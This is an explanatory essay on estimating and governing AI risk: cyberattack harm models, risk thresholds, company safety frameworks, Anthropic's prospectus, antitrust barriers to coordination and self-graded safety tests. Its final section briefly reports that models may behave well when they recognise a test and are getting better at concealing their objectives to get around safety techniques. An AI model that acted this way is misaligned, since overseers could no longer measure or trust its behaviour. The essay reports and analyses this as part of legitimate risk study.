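Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. Each attack has a 50% chance of getting into the network, then a 40% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of locking the files. The overall chance of success is therefore 10%, which gives 200 successful attacks a year. If each does $1 million of damage, the yearly harm is $200 million.

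Now suppose that AI brings in 20 more groups, lets each group attempt 25 attacks a year, and raises the chance of getting in to 75%. The overall chance of success rises to 15%, so there are 450 successful attacks and $450 million of harm. Together, these three modest changes more than double the damage.

Experts can't know such numbers exactly, so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, they give three values for each estimate. A computer then draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies these values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

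Murray and colleagues found that the AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing (tricking people with fake messages). It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and spying by governments. They think this was partly because the estimators' ranges were too narrow and left out some of the worst outcomes.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. For the rest, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The finding that AI mostly helps attackers is therefore more believable than any of the estimated amounts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

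The method is weakest for the worst disasters. It relies on experts' estimates of average damage, which may depend heavily on rare and enormous losses that people find hard to imagine. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such losses separately. The method also can't easily handle a completely new kind of attack, because there is no existing number of attacks to multiply. In other respects the estimates may be too high, because the models assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders get no new tools.

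Multiplying probability by severity may stop being useful when the harm is extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity seem infinite, which is close to Weitzman's problem.

### Risk thresholds and warning signs

A company that doesn't trust a single adjusted figure can set limits instead. A risk threshold is the highest risk it will accept, for example a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from one release. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, whatever the estimated risk. A key risk indicator is a measurement that tends to rise with the danger, such as a score on a hacking test.

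A risk limit differs from adjusted profit mainly in that higher earnings can't justify exceeding it. If full release in the earlier example earned $15 billion instead of $4 billion, adjusted profit at a 1% risk would be +$5 billion and the company would go ahead, but a limit of 0.1% would still forbid it. However, a limit on each release doesn't control the total risk, since ten releases at 0.1% each add up to about 1%.

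A threshold for actual damage is hard to enforce. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AI raised the cost by 20%, the extra $100 billion would cross some AI companies' damage thresholds. But that increase is about 0.1% of world GDP and far smaller than the uncertainty about present losses, and the paper concludes that nobody could detect it directly.

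Companies therefore need earlier warning signs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all companies test whether their models can complete the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but two released in April 2026 have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 in its most recent evaluation. Under the proposal, a company would have to add safeguards once it could show that a model's completion rate was above zero.

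In practice, one success would be enough to show that, so the number of attempts matters. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues sensibly want companies to fix the number of attempts, and the computing power for each, before the test starts.

They also estimate how the harm depends on who can use the model. To keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were public. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The numbers are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, and they aren't evidence that any company's customer checks are good enough. But their proposed warning sign doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

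### What companies publish

The leading companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that METR examined twelve companies' policies in 2025 and found such thresholds in nine. Nine policies also described conditions for halting a model's release, and eight described conditions for halting its development.

Companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a measure of risk but gives no number. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests its models for cyberattack ability.

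None of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability for a cyber disaster. OpenAI's framework does define severe harm, as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In reports on whether its own models might sabotage its work, Anthropic has called the risk very low but not negligible, which could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

Outsiders can check probabilities much less easily than test results, which is a reason to avoid them. But Murray and colleagues argue that without any estimate of risk, a company can't show how much its safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are sufficient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests, and that they have no good way to combine different kinds of risk into an overall judgement.

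In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 30% of the document describes risks, but in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it treats them as harms to shareholders and not to everyone else. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" that would disclose, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

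Most of his examples are harms that have already happened, such as a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagging people in the Netherlands. Like counts of incidents, a statement based only on such cases would miss a growing risk of catastrophe. To cover that risk, the statement would also need forecasts like those of Murray and colleagues.

### Whether companies have given up revenue for safety

AI companies have occasionally restricted their products for safety reasons, but it is hard to tell how much revenue this has cost them. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months. The delay cost it little revenue because it had almost no commercial products then. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk for biology but released it with extra safeguards.

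Restricting Claude Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic more. In April 2026, the company gave this model only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Outsiders can't calculate the lost sales, partly because Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to serve everyone. The company's annualized revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion in October.

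Anthropic also refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns that the dispute could cause further lost sales. This is fairly clear evidence that a company will risk revenue for a principle, but the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, not whether to release a new one.

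Anthropic has more legal freedom than most companies to make such choices. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The company could therefore turn down the $4 billion release in the example. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much profit directors should give up for a given reduction in risk. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

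### Rivals and antitrust law

A company that adjusts for risk may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that the company won't slow down alone. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its own framework.

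Companies can end up releasing a dangerous model even if they all count harm to others. Suppose the company in the example has a rival with a similar model. If one company releases its model, it earns $4 billion and creates a 1% chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. If both release, each earns $3 billion and the chance rises only to 1.2%, because attackers would already have had one such model.

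If the rival has already released, the company adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk, or $2 billion of expected harm. Its adjusted profit is $1 billion, so it releases too. The rival can reason the same way. Together they earn $6 billion and cause $12 billion of expected harm, although each would have held back if it had expected the other to hold back.

Counting only this added harm, or "marginal risk", is reasonable when a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI's framework allows for it. But a company may be too quick to assume that a rival will release its model, and the company's own release may lead the rival to do so.

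American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to solve this by agreeing with each other. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what is allowed.

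A lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but good intentions may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement to delay products would probably carry more legal risk than a shared method of testing them. A company that subtracts expected harm from its own profits, without agreeing to do so with other companies, shouldn't have this problem.

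### When companies grade themselves

Companies often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they have billions of dollars at stake. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing any one safety test. If the company runs five different tests and reports only the best result, the model has a 97% chance of appearing safe.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The law applies to safety tests as much as to revenue. Developers may train a model until it passes a test without removing the danger, and a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less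 able to measure their alignment.

Charging an AI company's product teams for expected harm, as Microsoft has charged its divisions for carbon emissions since 2012, could make the problem worse. In the release example, a team would pay $10 billion at a 1% risk and $5 billion at 0.5%. It could save $5 billion by making the model safer, or by persuading the people who estimate the risk to choose a lower number. Persuading them would usually cost less, so the estimators should not work for anyone who gains from the release.
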